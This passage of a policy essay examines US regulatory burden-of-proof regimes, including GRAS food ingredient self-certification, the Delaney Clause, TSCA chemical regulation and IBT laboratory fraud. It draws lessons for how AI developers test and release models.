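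A company that does send a notice can withdraw it if the FDA raises difficult questions. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) explains that the agency then announces in a published letter that it has stopped evaluating the notice, and the company remains free to sell the ingredient. Of the 274 notices that GAO counted from 1998 to 2008, companies withdrew 41 and later resubmitted 16 of those. For 16 other notices, the FDA found an insufficient basis for the company's conclusion that the ingredient was safe. That finding does not by itself stop sales, because the agency must still take enforcement action.

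So a company with a weak case loses little by withdrawing. A drug company that withdrew its application would have nothing to sell.

### Who makes the decisions

*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined all 451 notices on the FDA's website that companies had sent the agency between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer had made the safety decision in 22% of cases, an employee of a consulting firm in 13%, and a panel selected by the manufacturer or its consultant in 64%. None of the decisions came from a standing panel chosen by a third party.

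That result was almost inevitable, because the law leaves the decision to the company, and anyone a company employs or hires has a financial tie to it. More strikingly, just ten people filled 43% of the seats on the 290 panels, and one person sat on 128 of them. A critic quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* replied that Neltner and colleagues should be pleased that such an eminent toxicologist had been involved.

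The FDA issued draft advice in 2017 on choosing independent panels. Matouskova and colleagues looked at 403 notices from 2015 to 2020 and found that none of the panels convened after the advice had followed it. Seven people held 46% of the seats. (Neltner worked on both studies, and by the second was at the Environmental Defense Fund, which had sued the FDA over the GRAS rule.)

Matouskova and colleagues infer that companies keep hiring these experts because the experts tend to agree with them. Companies may also rehire them because they are good at the job and know what the FDA wants to see. An independent panel could help separate these explanations by re-examining a random sample of decisions without knowing who had made them. Neither study did this, and Neltner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that conflicts of interest had changed any decision. Neltner and colleagues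 also had no comparable data on decisions that companies never reported, which might well be worse.

Earlier research by Neltner and others estimated that companies had cleared about 1,000 substances without notifying the FDA. The agency seldom looked for them. Neltner and colleagues found only one occasion between 1997 and 2012 when it asked for a GRAS decision it had not received. After reports of injuries and deaths among young drinkers, it asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had concluded that the caffeine was GRAS. None had, and the FDA sent warning letters. The companies apparently all removed the caffeine.

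### Tara flour

In spring 2022 the meal company Daily Harvest distributed about 28,000 units of a frozen lentil and leek dish that contained tara flour, an ingredient FDA had not approved as an additive. Customers reported stomach and liver illness, and the company recalled the product on 17 June. FDA's *Investigation of Adverse Event Reports* (2022) lists 393 reports of illness, 133 hospitalisations and no deaths.

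Daily Harvest investigated the outbreak and identified tara flour as a possible cause. Nearly two years after the recall, the FDA (2024) announced that tara flour was not GRAS, because there was too little data on its use in food and no history of safe use. The agency had still found no evidence that the flour caused the outbreak.

The FDA's finding shows that an ingredient with too little safety data to qualify as GRAS could reach thousands of customers. The lack of data was enough to make the flour unlawful once the agency looked, but it had not kept the flour out of food before then. Critics often cite this case as proof that the GRAS system poisons people, which is more than the FDA found.

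### The case for GRAS, and the 2021 ruling

The best defence of the exemption is that it spares the FDA pointless work. By 2020 the agency oversaw about 78% of the US food supply and spent 19% of its budget on food. Reviewing every new use of a familiar starch would take staff away from contaminated food and riskier ingredients. The FDA struggled to keep up even with the notices it did receive, and from 2005 to 2008 it met its 180-day target in only 44% of completed reviews.

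Defenders also point out that GRAS ingredients must meet the same legal standard of safety as additives. The GRAS standard is stricter in one respect, because a company cannot rely solely on confidential data. This is a good defence of the standard, but it doesn't justify secrecy, because outsiders who don't know about a company's decision cannot check whether experts agree that the ingredient is safe.

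The Center for Food Safety and the Environmental Defense Fund challenged the 2016 rule in court. They argued that the FDA had unlawfully delegated its duty to manufacturers, and that the agency could not judge people's combined exposure to related chemicals without knowing what was in food. Judge Broderick ruled for the FDA in September 2021, finding that the law did not specify whether companies must report GRAS decisions and that the agency had reasonably chosen to save its resources and act after sale where necessary. Broderick called some of the groups' concerns legitimate but said it was up to Congress to address them.

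The ruling relied on a doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. The change matters to reformers because the FDA agreed in 2016 that it had no express authority to require notices.

### The 2026 proposal

In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending the practice of companies declaring ingredients GRAS without notifying the agency. The resulting proposed rule, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), was published on 11 August 2026. It would make notices compulsory, with seven exceptions, including uses that a "no questions" letter already covers. The proposal is open for public comment until 9 December and has not taken effect.

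The proposal would make notices compulsory only in a weak sense. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) explains that a company could start selling before the FDA had reviewed its notice. Failing to send one would not in itself make the food unlawful, and would only be a factor in deciding which substances the agency reviews after sale. Doubts about the FDA's authority may explain this caution. Sherman's *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (2026) reports that officials repeated at a webinar in October that the exemption from approval would remain.

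The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, called the proposal an important step but criticised its lack of clear enforcement (CSPI, 2026). The group added that the FDA still would not have a full picture of the chemicals already in food. That seems right, but a list of what companies are adding would improve on the current situation, even if some of them ignored the rule.

### When an AI developer clears its own model

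Some AI developers also judge for themselves whether a model is safe to release. They set a threshold for dangerous capabilities, test the model and conclude that it falls below the threshold. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelled it "experimental" and opened it to free users within days. It did not publish a model card, where developers usually report their safety tests, until 16 April. Before then, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had already tested the model for safety. According to a fuller report published later, the model was below all the danger levels in Google's own policy but had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

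Google may have tested the model well, but for three weeks its users had to take the company's word for it, much as people who eat an unreported ingredient do. Google also had more freedom than a food company because it set the threshold itself. A food company has to meet a standard set by law, and its conclusion that an ingredient is safe is valid only if qualified experts generally agree.

Applied to AI, that last condition would let a small, old model skip detailed review, as vinegar does, because experts would readily agree that it cannot help anyone build a weapon. The strongest models would not qualify, because experts disagree about whether tests can show this for them.

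Compulsory notice would add less than the other proposed GRAS reforms if applied to public releases of AI models, because developers already announce those. It would be more useful for models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders may not know exist.

Review by named independent experts would help only if someone other than the AI developer chose them. GRAS notices already name the panel members, which let researchers count repeat appointments, but companies kept appointing the same people. AI developers would also draw on a small pool of specialists, many of whom have worked for one of the developers.

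The practice of publishing the reasoning behind a safety claim would carry over best to AI. A developer would have to publish its threshold, its test results, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities and why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside researchers could then check whether the developer tried hard enough and whether it changed the threshold after seeing the results. Some US states now require developers to publish part of this. The developer could withhold details that would help someone build a weapon and give them only to a regulator. Publication has to come no later than release, especially for a downloadable model, which the developer cannot recall.

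## The ban on cancer-causing food additives, from 1958

For most kinds of harm, the 1958 food additives law lets a company argue that people will eat too little of an additive for it to hurt them. But under the law's *Delaney Clause*, the FDA cannot consider an additive safe at any dose once it finds that the additive causes cancer in people or animals.

James Delaney, a congressman from New York, proposed the clause after the FDA allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. He told Congress that this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked", according to *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a decision on the clause by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Congress adopted almost the same rule for colours in 1960 and for residues of animal drugs in 1968.

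### What nobody may argue

The clause leaves some room for scientific judgement. Toxicologists must find damaged tissue in hundreds of animals, decide which growths are tumours and which tumours are malignant, and compare the dosed animals with undosed ones. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, notes that the FDA's parent department dropped its opposition to the clause only after a revision confirmed that the agency could exercise this judgement.

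But once the FDA concludes that an additive causes cancer, it cannot approve it, even if it agrees with the company that the additive is useful or that the risk is tiny. The company still has the burden of persuasion, but no evidence can meet it.

The reason was that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, as Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, told Congress in 1960 (recounted in the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young*, 1987). Flemming said that if scientists ever found a sound way to do it, the department would ask Congress for the power to set safe doses.

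The clause also applies to tests at doses far above what people eat. Researchers use such doses because animal studies are small. Suppose an additive causes cancer in 1 person in 10,000. If rats are equally sensitive, a study of 50 rats at a comparable dose would have a 0.5% chance of producing even one case. If the risk rises in proportion to the dose, a dose 1,000 times larger would cause cancer in one rat in ten, and the study would almost certainly detect it. The assumption of proportional risk is the weak point, because some substances may cause tumours only at high doses. The clause bans those substances too.

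### Saccharin

In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, a sweetener used since the early 1900s and particularly valued by diabetics. Canadian researchers had found cancer in rats that ate large amounts of it. Officials said they had no choice under the law, according to American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine*. In April they offered to allow saccharin as tablets and powder, but not in prepared foods or drinks.

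After a public outcry, Congress suspended the ban for 18 months, and products with saccharin carried warning labels instead. Later studies were reassuring. The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991, and in 2000 the government's National Toxicology Program concluded that saccharin no longer belonged on its list of possible carcinogens. Congress repealed the warning requirements in 1996 and 2000.

So the clause would have removed saccharin on evidence that scientists later discounted. Congress could correct this because millions of people wanted it, but an obscure preservative would have had few defenders.

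### Better instruments, stricter law

Better detection instruments matter for substances that get into food unintentionally, such as chemicals that leach from packaging. They don't change the legal position of a company that puts a sweetener in food, because the company already knows it is there.

The D.C. Circuit's *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979) concerned plastic drinks bottles made with acrylonitrile. The FDA had at first allowed up to 300 parts per billion of the chemical to pass into food, but it banned the bottles after tests showed harm to laboratory animals. The makers then produced a new bottle, and tests that could detect as little as 10 parts per billion found no acrylonitrile in the liquid inside. But the FDA calculated from older bottles that some must be getting through. In theory some always does, because any two substances in contact mix slightly. By the time the court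 ruled, chemists could detect 0.1 parts per billion.

The court sent the case back and said that the FDA could disregard a negligible trace when deciding whether a substance was a "food additive". The 1958 Delaney Clause covers only food additives, so this helped the FDA even though the court did not rule on the clause itself.

According to Felsot (1998), laboratories in the early 1950s could detect pesticides in soil and plants at parts per million. By 1998 they could routinely detect parts per billion and, increasingly, parts per trillion.

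A ban on any detectable amount becomes stricter as instruments improve. Suppose that 10 parts per billion of some carcinogen in the diet carries a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, and that the risk is proportional to the dose. With an instrument that can detect one part per million, the ban begins at a risk of 1 in 10,000. At one part per billion it begins at 1 in 10 million, and at one part per trillion at 1 in 10 billion. The rule has become a million times stricter with no change to its wording. There is no obvious point at which this would stop, since a litre of drink with one part per trillion of acrylonitrile still contains about 11 trillion molecules of it.

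More sensitive animal tests also brought more substances under the clause. A cosmetics trade group told the D.C. Circuit that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 by 1978, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. The group listed vitamins C and D among the animal carcinogens.

In 1962, Congress made an exception for livestock, allowing farmers to use carcinogenic drugs such as the hormone DES if a test approved by the FDA found no residue in the meat. The FDA calculates the concentration that would pose no significant risk and requires a test that can reliably detect that much. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995) that the FDA need not switch to a more sensitive test when one becomes available. But if a test does reveal a residue, the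 agency cannot call it "no residue", however small the risk.

Representative Leonor Sullivan opposed the exception, arguing that a test may find nothing today simply because it is a poor test. The government had recently spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from the market because residues were found in a product that officials had thought safe.

### One in 19 billion

In 1986 the FDA tried to exempt tiny risks from the clause. It approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. The FDA proposed to overlook any risk below 1 in a million, which is about the risk from eating one peanut every 250 days with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural poison.

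Public Citizen sued and won. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial but held, "with some reluctance", that the law allowed no exception. A House committee had rejected scientists' proposal to let experts approve minute amounts of a carcinogen. Members of Congress had also seen little to lose from a ban, since they thought colours offered only "eye appeal". The FDA also argued that a dye with a trivial risk to people does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The court rejected this because it would let the agency use a small human risk to deny the results of its own animal tests.

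Both risks were described as "trivial", but they differed greatly. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had used both dyes throughout their lives, the panel's worst-case figures imply about a 1 in 80 chance that the orange dye would have caused even one cancer in the whole population, while the red dye would have caused about 27.

The court also saw that the ban could make people less safe. A cosmetics maker that cannot use a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer could legally replace it with one that has a 1 in 10 million risk of some other serious harm.

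### Pesticides, and the 1996 law

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, could allow residues of a carcinogenic pesticide on raw food. But if processing concentrated the residue above the raw-food limit, the residue legally became an additive, and the clause banned it. Suppose the limit on grapes is 10 parts per million, and drying them leaves 15 in the raisins. The EPA would have to ban that residue, yet it could allow a more dangerous pesticide that did not concentrate. The National Academy of Sciences called this the "Delaney paradox" in 1987.

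The next year the EPA announced that it would overlook negligible risks, which it generally defined as one in a million or less, according to GAO. In *Les v. Reilly*, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the EPA could not do this. The case covered four pesticides, including benomyl on raisins and tomato products. The judges acknowledged criticism of the clause but said only Congress could change it.

In August 1996, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause, as Cross (1997) explains in *The Consequences of Consensus*. The new standard for residues was a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, so the EPA could consider the dose. The clause still covers other food additives and colours, although several newspapers reported that Congress had abolished it.

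### Red No. 3

The best-known recent use of the clause concerns Red No. 3, a dye in foods and medicines. In 1990 the FDA stopped allowing it in cosmetics because of thyroid tumours in rats, but left in place the dye's 1969 approval for food and drugs taken by mouth, according to Akin Gump's *In Waning Days of the Current Administration, FDA Announces Red No. 3*. In 2022, advocacy groups petitioned against the remaining uses.

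In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked the approval of Red No. 3 "as a matter of law". The petition had cited two studies in which male rats developed cancer after exposure to high levels of the dye. The agency said the dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that is specific to rats and "does not occur in humans". The decision is therefore not official evidence that Red No. 3 causes cancer in people. Food companies have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and makers of drugs that are swallowed have until 18 January 2028, according to Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025).

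The FDA (2026) applied the clause again in November, when it revoked permission to use methylene chloride, a solvent that causes cancer in laboratory animals, in inks for marking fruit and vegetables. The revocation takes effect on 11 January 2027. In the 1980s the agency had declined to ban the same solvent for decaffeinating coffee, arguing that the risk was negligible. A separate petition asks the FDA to remove methylene chloride and three other solvents from food production, and Senator Cory Booker wrote to the agency in March 2026 urging it to approve the petition.

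### Is the clause a good rule?

The clause's main advantage is that it avoids an argument that regulators often lose. To estimate a risk of 1 in 9 million, scientists must assume how people use the product and how the effects of high doses in rats translate to low doses in people. Companies can dispute every assumption for years. Under the clause, the FDA needs only one finding, and outsiders with little money can force a decision by petition, as they did with Red No. 3.

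The rule is also supposed to be quick, but an automatic rule doesn't help much if officials can put off applying it. The FDA proposed to ban saccharin soon after the Canadian results, but it took 35 years to extend its decision on Red No. 3 from cosmetics to food.

The main objection to the clause is that it ignores dose. Armstrong and Dunaif, in *Food Additive Reform*, argue for repeal partly because the FDA had to ban six synthetic flavours that it considered safe. Losing a colour or a flavour may be acceptable for the sake of a simple rule. Much more was at stake with saccharin, and banning vitamin C would be absurd.

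The clause also gives companies a reason to avoid testing. They must submit safety data to get a new additive approved, but once they have approval, they gain little from another cancer study. If the study finds that the additive causes cancer, they have to stop selling it. If the clause took dose into account, such a finding might only lead to a lower limit. Merrill observes that when Congress has required new tests of old chemicals, the tests have often found tumours. That fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the older tests were also less sensitive.

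### What "any detectable ability" would mean for AI

Suppose a law banned the release of any AI model that detectably helped people make biological weapons. Almost any model that can answer biology questions might give some help, so which models the law banned would depend on how thoroughly testers looked for it.

The smallest benefit detectable in an uplift trial depends largely on the number of participants. If 5% succeed without the model, a trial needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, and about 8,200 in each group to detect a rise to 6%. A developer that ran its own trials would have a strong incentive to keep them small. If a regulator ran them, the law would get stricter as the regulator's budget grew, because larger trials could detect smaller benefits.

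The comparison with chemistry can mislead when elicitation improves. A better laboratory instrument doesn't change how much of the carcinogen is in the food, but when testers find a better way to use a model, attackers may find it too, so the model is more dangerous than anyone had thought. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, exploited far more software flaws once another team had built better tools around it. A regulator should want its decision to change in such cases.

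A rule that sets a specific limit on ability, like the margin for diabetes drugs, can treat the two cases differently. If the limit were a rise of ten percentage points in novices' success rate, a large trial that found a one-point rise would support the developer's case for release. But if better elicitation increased the rise to 15 points, the developer could not release the model.

The 1962 exception for livestock drugs worked similarly, since the FDA first chose a level and then approved a test that could detect it. An AI regulator could not keep the same test for long, for the reason Sullivan gave. It would have to keep updating the elicitation methods while keeping the level fixed.

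Someone would still have to choose the level, and developers would lobby over it. Ten points may be far too many for a weapon that could kill thousands. A flat ban avoids that dispute, but it is easiest to justify when the banned thing has little value, as Congress believed was true of food colours. Few dangerous AI abilities have so little value. For example, a model that can find security flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people trying to fix them.

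## The US chemicals law that left the burden on the regulator, from 1976

By the 1970s, drugs and new food additives needed approval before sale, but most industrial chemicals did not. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) gave the EPA authority over the chemicals in products such as paints, plastics and solvents. The agency could ban a chemical, limit its uses or require warning labels. But it had the burden of persuasion for each of these actions, and it usually had to gather the evidence as well.

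### Evidence to get evidence

About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. TSCA let companies keep selling each one unless the agency made a case against it. By 1994 the EPA had reviewed the risks of about 1,200, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994). The EPA thought some 16,000 might be of concern because of their structure and the amounts produced. At its rate of about 100 reviews a year, it would have needed about 160 years to review them.

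TSCA's exemption for the 62,000 chemicals already on the market had no end date. Congress could hardly have taken them all off the market until someone had reviewed them, but it could have given companies a deadline for producing safety data, as Europe did in 2007 with its "no data, no market" rule.

The EPA could order companies to test an existing chemical only by issuing a formal rule, and only after making the findings described in GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005). It had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that companies produced it in substantial quantities and a lot of it reached people or the environment. It also had to find that the existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary.

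Suppose the EPA suspects that a solvent in furniture glue damages the liver, but nobody has tested it on animals. To make the first finding, the agency needs some sign of toxicity, perhaps from a similar chemical, and some idea of how much workers inhale. The second finding requires figures on production and exposure, which the manufacturer is best placed to supply, but no sign of toxicity. If the EPA cannot support either finding, it cannot order the study that would show whether the solvent damages the liver, and the solvent stays on sale.

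The EPA told GAO that a test rule could take 24 to 30 months and cost the agency up to $234,000. By 2005 the agency had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, or about 0.3%.

Like the Delaney Clause, TSCA gave companies a reason to avoid testing. They had to tell the EPA about any data showing a substantial risk, but a company that ran no tests had nothing to report.

### Ninety days for new chemicals

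A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The notice described the chemical, its expected uses and volume, and any test data the company had. TSCA did not require the company to have such data, and the EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included health or safety data. When a notice had none, EPA staff predicted the chemical's toxicity mainly by comparing it with similar chemicals.

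If the EPA did not act in time, the company could start production. The agency could impose temporary controls until it had more data, but by 1994 it had done so for only a small percentage of new chemicals.

The EPA also had to rely on the company's forecasts of how people would use the chemical. A company might notify the EPA of a specialist adhesive with expected sales of five tonnes a year, then sell thousands of tonnes of it for carpets. The company didn't have to update its notice unless the EPA had issued a separate rule on new uses of that chemical.

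Outsiders could do little to fill these gaps. About 95% of notices contained information the company claimed was confidential, and the EPA generally could not share it even with state regulators.

### Twenty years of missing data

In 1997 the Environmental Defense Fund examined a sample of 100 high-volume chemicals and found that 71% lacked the basic public data needed to screen them for health hazards. In 1998 the EPA surveyed nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It found no basic toxicity data for 43% of them and a full set for only 7%.

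Embarrassed by these results, chemical companies agreed to supply data voluntarily, and the programme eventually covered about 2,800 chemicals. That was far more than the EPA had achieved with two decades of test rules. But the industry left out 300 of the chemicals on the original list, and the EPA had to go back to making rules to get data on those. Even where companies supplied data, the agency had to prove an unreasonable risk before it could restrict a chemical.

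In TSCA's first 18 years, the EPA restricted nine chemicals, four new and five existing. One of the existing chemicals was asbestos. Another was PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals that TSCA itself required the EPA to act on.

### Ten years of work on asbestos

Asbestos should have been an easy case, because scientists had studied it for decades and its fibres cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The EPA started work on a rule in 1979. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In July 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products, in three stages ending in 1996. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less. The estimated cost was $450 million to $800 million, or about $2 million to $5 million per life.

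The industry sued. The Asbestos Information Association (1989), a trade group, called the ban an "unfounded, politically convenient attack". In October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban. Judge Jerry Smith wrote in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) that the agency had failed to support its rule with "substantial evidence". The 1962 drug law also requires "substantial evidence", but the company has to supply it.

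TSCA required the EPA to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". It listed seven kinds of restriction, which the court read as running from the most burdensome, a total ban, to the least, notices to customers. To justify a ban, the EPA had to show that no less burdensome restriction would protect people adequately. The agency had considered five options in detail, but all were bans that differed only in their dates. It had not estimated how many lives labels or stricter workplace controls would save, because it believed that no exposure was safe. Smith replied that Congress had not asked the EPA to eliminate all risk.

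The court also faulted the EPA for ignoring the risks of asbestos substitutes, reasoning that a death caused by a substitute counts as much as one caused by asbestos. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that the ban would prevent, and Smith was "tempted to uphold" that part of it. But engineers commissioned by the EPA warned that asbestos-free replacement brakes might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones, and the agency did not estimate how many people might die in crashes as a result. It also did not assess the cancer risk from PVC pipe, the most likely substitute for asbestos pipe, although it had estimated in separate proceedings that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year.

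The average combined products with very different costs per life saved. Banning asbestos pipe would cost $128 million to $227 million and save about three lives. Banning asbestos shingles would cost at least $23 million and save, on average, a third of a life.

For gaskets, almost 80% of the expected benefit depended on exposure figures that the EPA had taken from similar activities and adopted after its hearings closed, so the companies had no chance to question them.

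Smith did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous, and he rejected the companies' argument that the EPA should have treated different types of fibre differently. The ban still applied to new uses and to products that nobody was making when the EPA issued the rule.

### Was the court right?

Nakayama (1992) defended the decision on the ground that a regulator must weigh the benefits of a ban against the drawbacks of doing without the product. Much of the court's criticism was fair. A ban on asbestos brakes could cause more deaths among motorists than it prevented among mechanics, and the EPA had not checked whether it would.

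But under the court's test, the EPA might have to make 70 comparisons for ten products and seven kinds of restriction, using data on costs and exposure that companies largely controlled and could dispute.

Some of the EPA's mistakes also made its case look weaker than it was. It counted lives saved only up to 2000, although asbestos can take decades to kill. Smith said this period was far too short, and the agency could not use the uncounted lives to justify enormous costs. The missing analysis might have favoured the ban, but because the EPA had the burden of persuasion, asbestos stayed on sale. The same gaps in a drug company's application would have kept its drug off the market.

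Rothschild (2024) notes that after this defeat the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the old law. The court's ruling only partly explains why the EPA restricted so few chemicals, since it had restricted very few before 1991 too. The agency had generally interpreted TSCA to mean that it should preferably use other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, where they applied.

### What changed in 2016

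Congress rewrote much of TSCA in 2016 with the Lautenberg Act. Previously, a company could start making a new chemical if the EPA missed its review deadline. Now it must wait until the agency decides whether the chemical is likely to present an unreasonable risk, as drug makers have had to wait for approval since 1962.

The EPA can also require tests by order, without the slow process of making a rule. If it needs data to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one, it must explain why it needs the test, but it doesn't have to show first that the chemical may be dangerous. It must judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. It considers cost only when it chooses a restriction, and it no longer has to choose the "least burdensome" one.

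However, the law still does not require a minimum set of tests for new chemicals. Existing chemicals stay on sale while the EPA evaluates them, and the agency still needs substantial evidence to restrict one. The law required the EPA to have at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019, and it allows up to three and a half years for each. If the agency evaluated 20 chemicals at a time and took the full three and a half years for each, evaluating 1,000 would take 175 years.

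The EPA has struggled even with this workload. GAO reported in 2023 that the agency had missed most of the new deadlines and typically finished fewer than 10% of its new-chemical reviews within 90 days. Industry groups complain that the delays keep out new chemicals that may be safer than the old ones. This is a reasonable complaint, because a company can keep selling an old solvent while its replacement waits for review. Health groups reply that the delays are a reason to hire more reviewers and act faster on old chemicals, and that approving new chemicals faster without data would repeat the mistake of 1976.

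### New rules return to court

In March 2024, almost 35 years after its first attempt, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. Companies have years to phase out some uses. The agency had at first left "legacy uses", such as insulation already in buildings, out of its risk evaluation, but the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2019 that it had to include them (EPA, 2021). Companies challenged the 2024 ban as well. In 2025 the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule, then dropped that plan within weeks.

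The EPA's rule on methylene chloride gave courts their first chance to review a restriction under the 2016 law. Fumes from this solvent have killed dozens of people, many of them workers stripping paint. In 2020 the EPA judged 53 uses separately and found that 47 posed an unreasonable risk to health (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). It later replaced these findings with a single finding for the whole chemical. Its 2024 rule banned 40 uses and allowed 13 under strict controls. These include a workplace air limit of 2 parts per million, averaged over eight hours, compared with the 25 allowed by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces.

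The Fifth Circuit struck down the whole rule on 15 September 2026. As Jones (2026) explains in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, the court held that the EPA must judge each use separately. It also found no substantial evidence for the agency's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. At the hearing in June 2025, judges questioned policies that the EPA had chosen not to defend, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025). In September 2025, the agency proposed to return to judging each use separately and to take protective equipment into account.

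The EPA may be able to rebuild much of the rule, because it found an unreasonable risk in 47 uses when it judged them separately. This could still be difficult, because the court also criticised the agency's methods for assessing risk. Bergeson's *The East Fork Decision* (2026) predicts that the ruling will affect other chemicals, because the EPA will need a stronger record whenever it acts under TSCA.

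Courts can also send a rule back for doing too little. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit told the EPA to reconsider its 2024 rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because the agency had not adequately dealt with waste and sewage sludge, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*. The rule stays in force while the EPA reconsiders it.

The EPA is loosening some rules itself. In December 2025 a court paused a lawsuit over the ban on many uses of perchloroethylene, another solvent, so that the agency could revise the ban (Bloomberg Law, *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule*, 2025). The agency has also repeatedly delayed a rule that makes companies report what they know about PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals". The Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to stop the latest delay (Borst, *Senate blocks move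 to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*, 2026).

The Senate has also been considering an overhaul of TSCA. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates warned that weakening the law would put children at risk (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Aidala, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026), and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

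### The power to order AI tests

Suppose Congress let an agency restrict dangerous AI models on TSCA's 1976 terms, and the agency suspected that a new model could help novices grow a virus. The agency would need an uplift trial with the model's filters switched off, since the public version might refuse the relevant questions. Only the developer could provide the unfiltered version. To order the developer to run the trial, the agency would first have to show, without the trial's results, that the model might be dangerous. The agency could therefore have the power to ban the model but never get the evidence it needed to use that power.

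An AI regulator would therefore need to be able to order tests without first finding a risk. The trigger could be a fact that doesn't depend on test results, such as the computing power used in training. TSCA's second route to a test rule partly worked this way, but the EPA had to argue about production and exposure chemical by chemical. A fixed threshold would avoid those arguments and spare small developers the cost of the tests.

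The order would also have to be quick, because developers often replace their best models within months. A test rule that took two years would produce data on a model few people still used.

This turnover makes exempting existing AI models less dangerous than exempting existing chemicals, at least for models that run on the developer's servers. For downloaded models, the regulator would need the power to order new tests as methods for drawing out a model's capabilities improve.

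The power to order tests would not be enough for an AI regulator that also had to prove that every milder measure would fail. It would have to show that filters, monitoring and access limits could not adequately reduce the risk, much as the EPA had to rule out labels and workplace controls for asbestos. It makes more sense to require the developer to show that its safeguards are enough, because it knows them best. If the regulator keeps the burden, it will need to test the safeguards as well as the model. Otherwise it would have to assume that attackers can get around the filters, and a court could reject that assumption, as the Fifth Circuit rejected the EPA's assumption about protective equipment.

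## Fabricated safety tests and the laboratory rules that followed, from 1976

Laws that make a company prove its product safe usually let the company choose and pay the laboratory that tests it, much as food companies pick their own GRAS panels. In the early 1970s, American regulators largely trusted the results. In 1976, the FDA found that the country's largest private testing laboratory had been inventing some of its results.

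### Industrial Bio-Test

Joseph Calandra founded Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) in 1953, and its main laboratory was in Northbrook, near Chicago. IBT ran about 22,000 toxicology studies for makers of drugs, pesticides and other products. The Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group, says IBT did 35 to 40% of all toxicology tests in the United States.

Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, noticed inconsistencies in an IBT study in 1976. The FDA inspected the laboratory and found that its raw data did not match its reports. The agency could have made that comparison years earlier. In March 1972, for example, the drug company Syntex sent it an IBT rat study of the arthritis drug Naprosyn, and that study later featured in the criminal charges.

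Mice at IBT regularly drowned in their feeding troughs, according to the Center for Media and Democracy, and the raw data included a code for animals "too badly decomposed" to examine. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, testified that wild rats got into the rooms, chewed the feet of caged rats and bred with escaped ones. Staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. This alone could ruin a cancer study, because a replacement rat has had less time to develop a tumour.

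In one study of PCBs, made by the chemical company Monsanto, nobody had weighed the rats for some periods. Smith also said he watched Paul Wright, who ran the rat laboratory, make up the missing weights. In a study of TCC, a Monsanto antibacterial used in soap, IBT reported that the rats had taken part for 24 months. According to the indictment, many had taken part for much less time, and the report left out many deaths.

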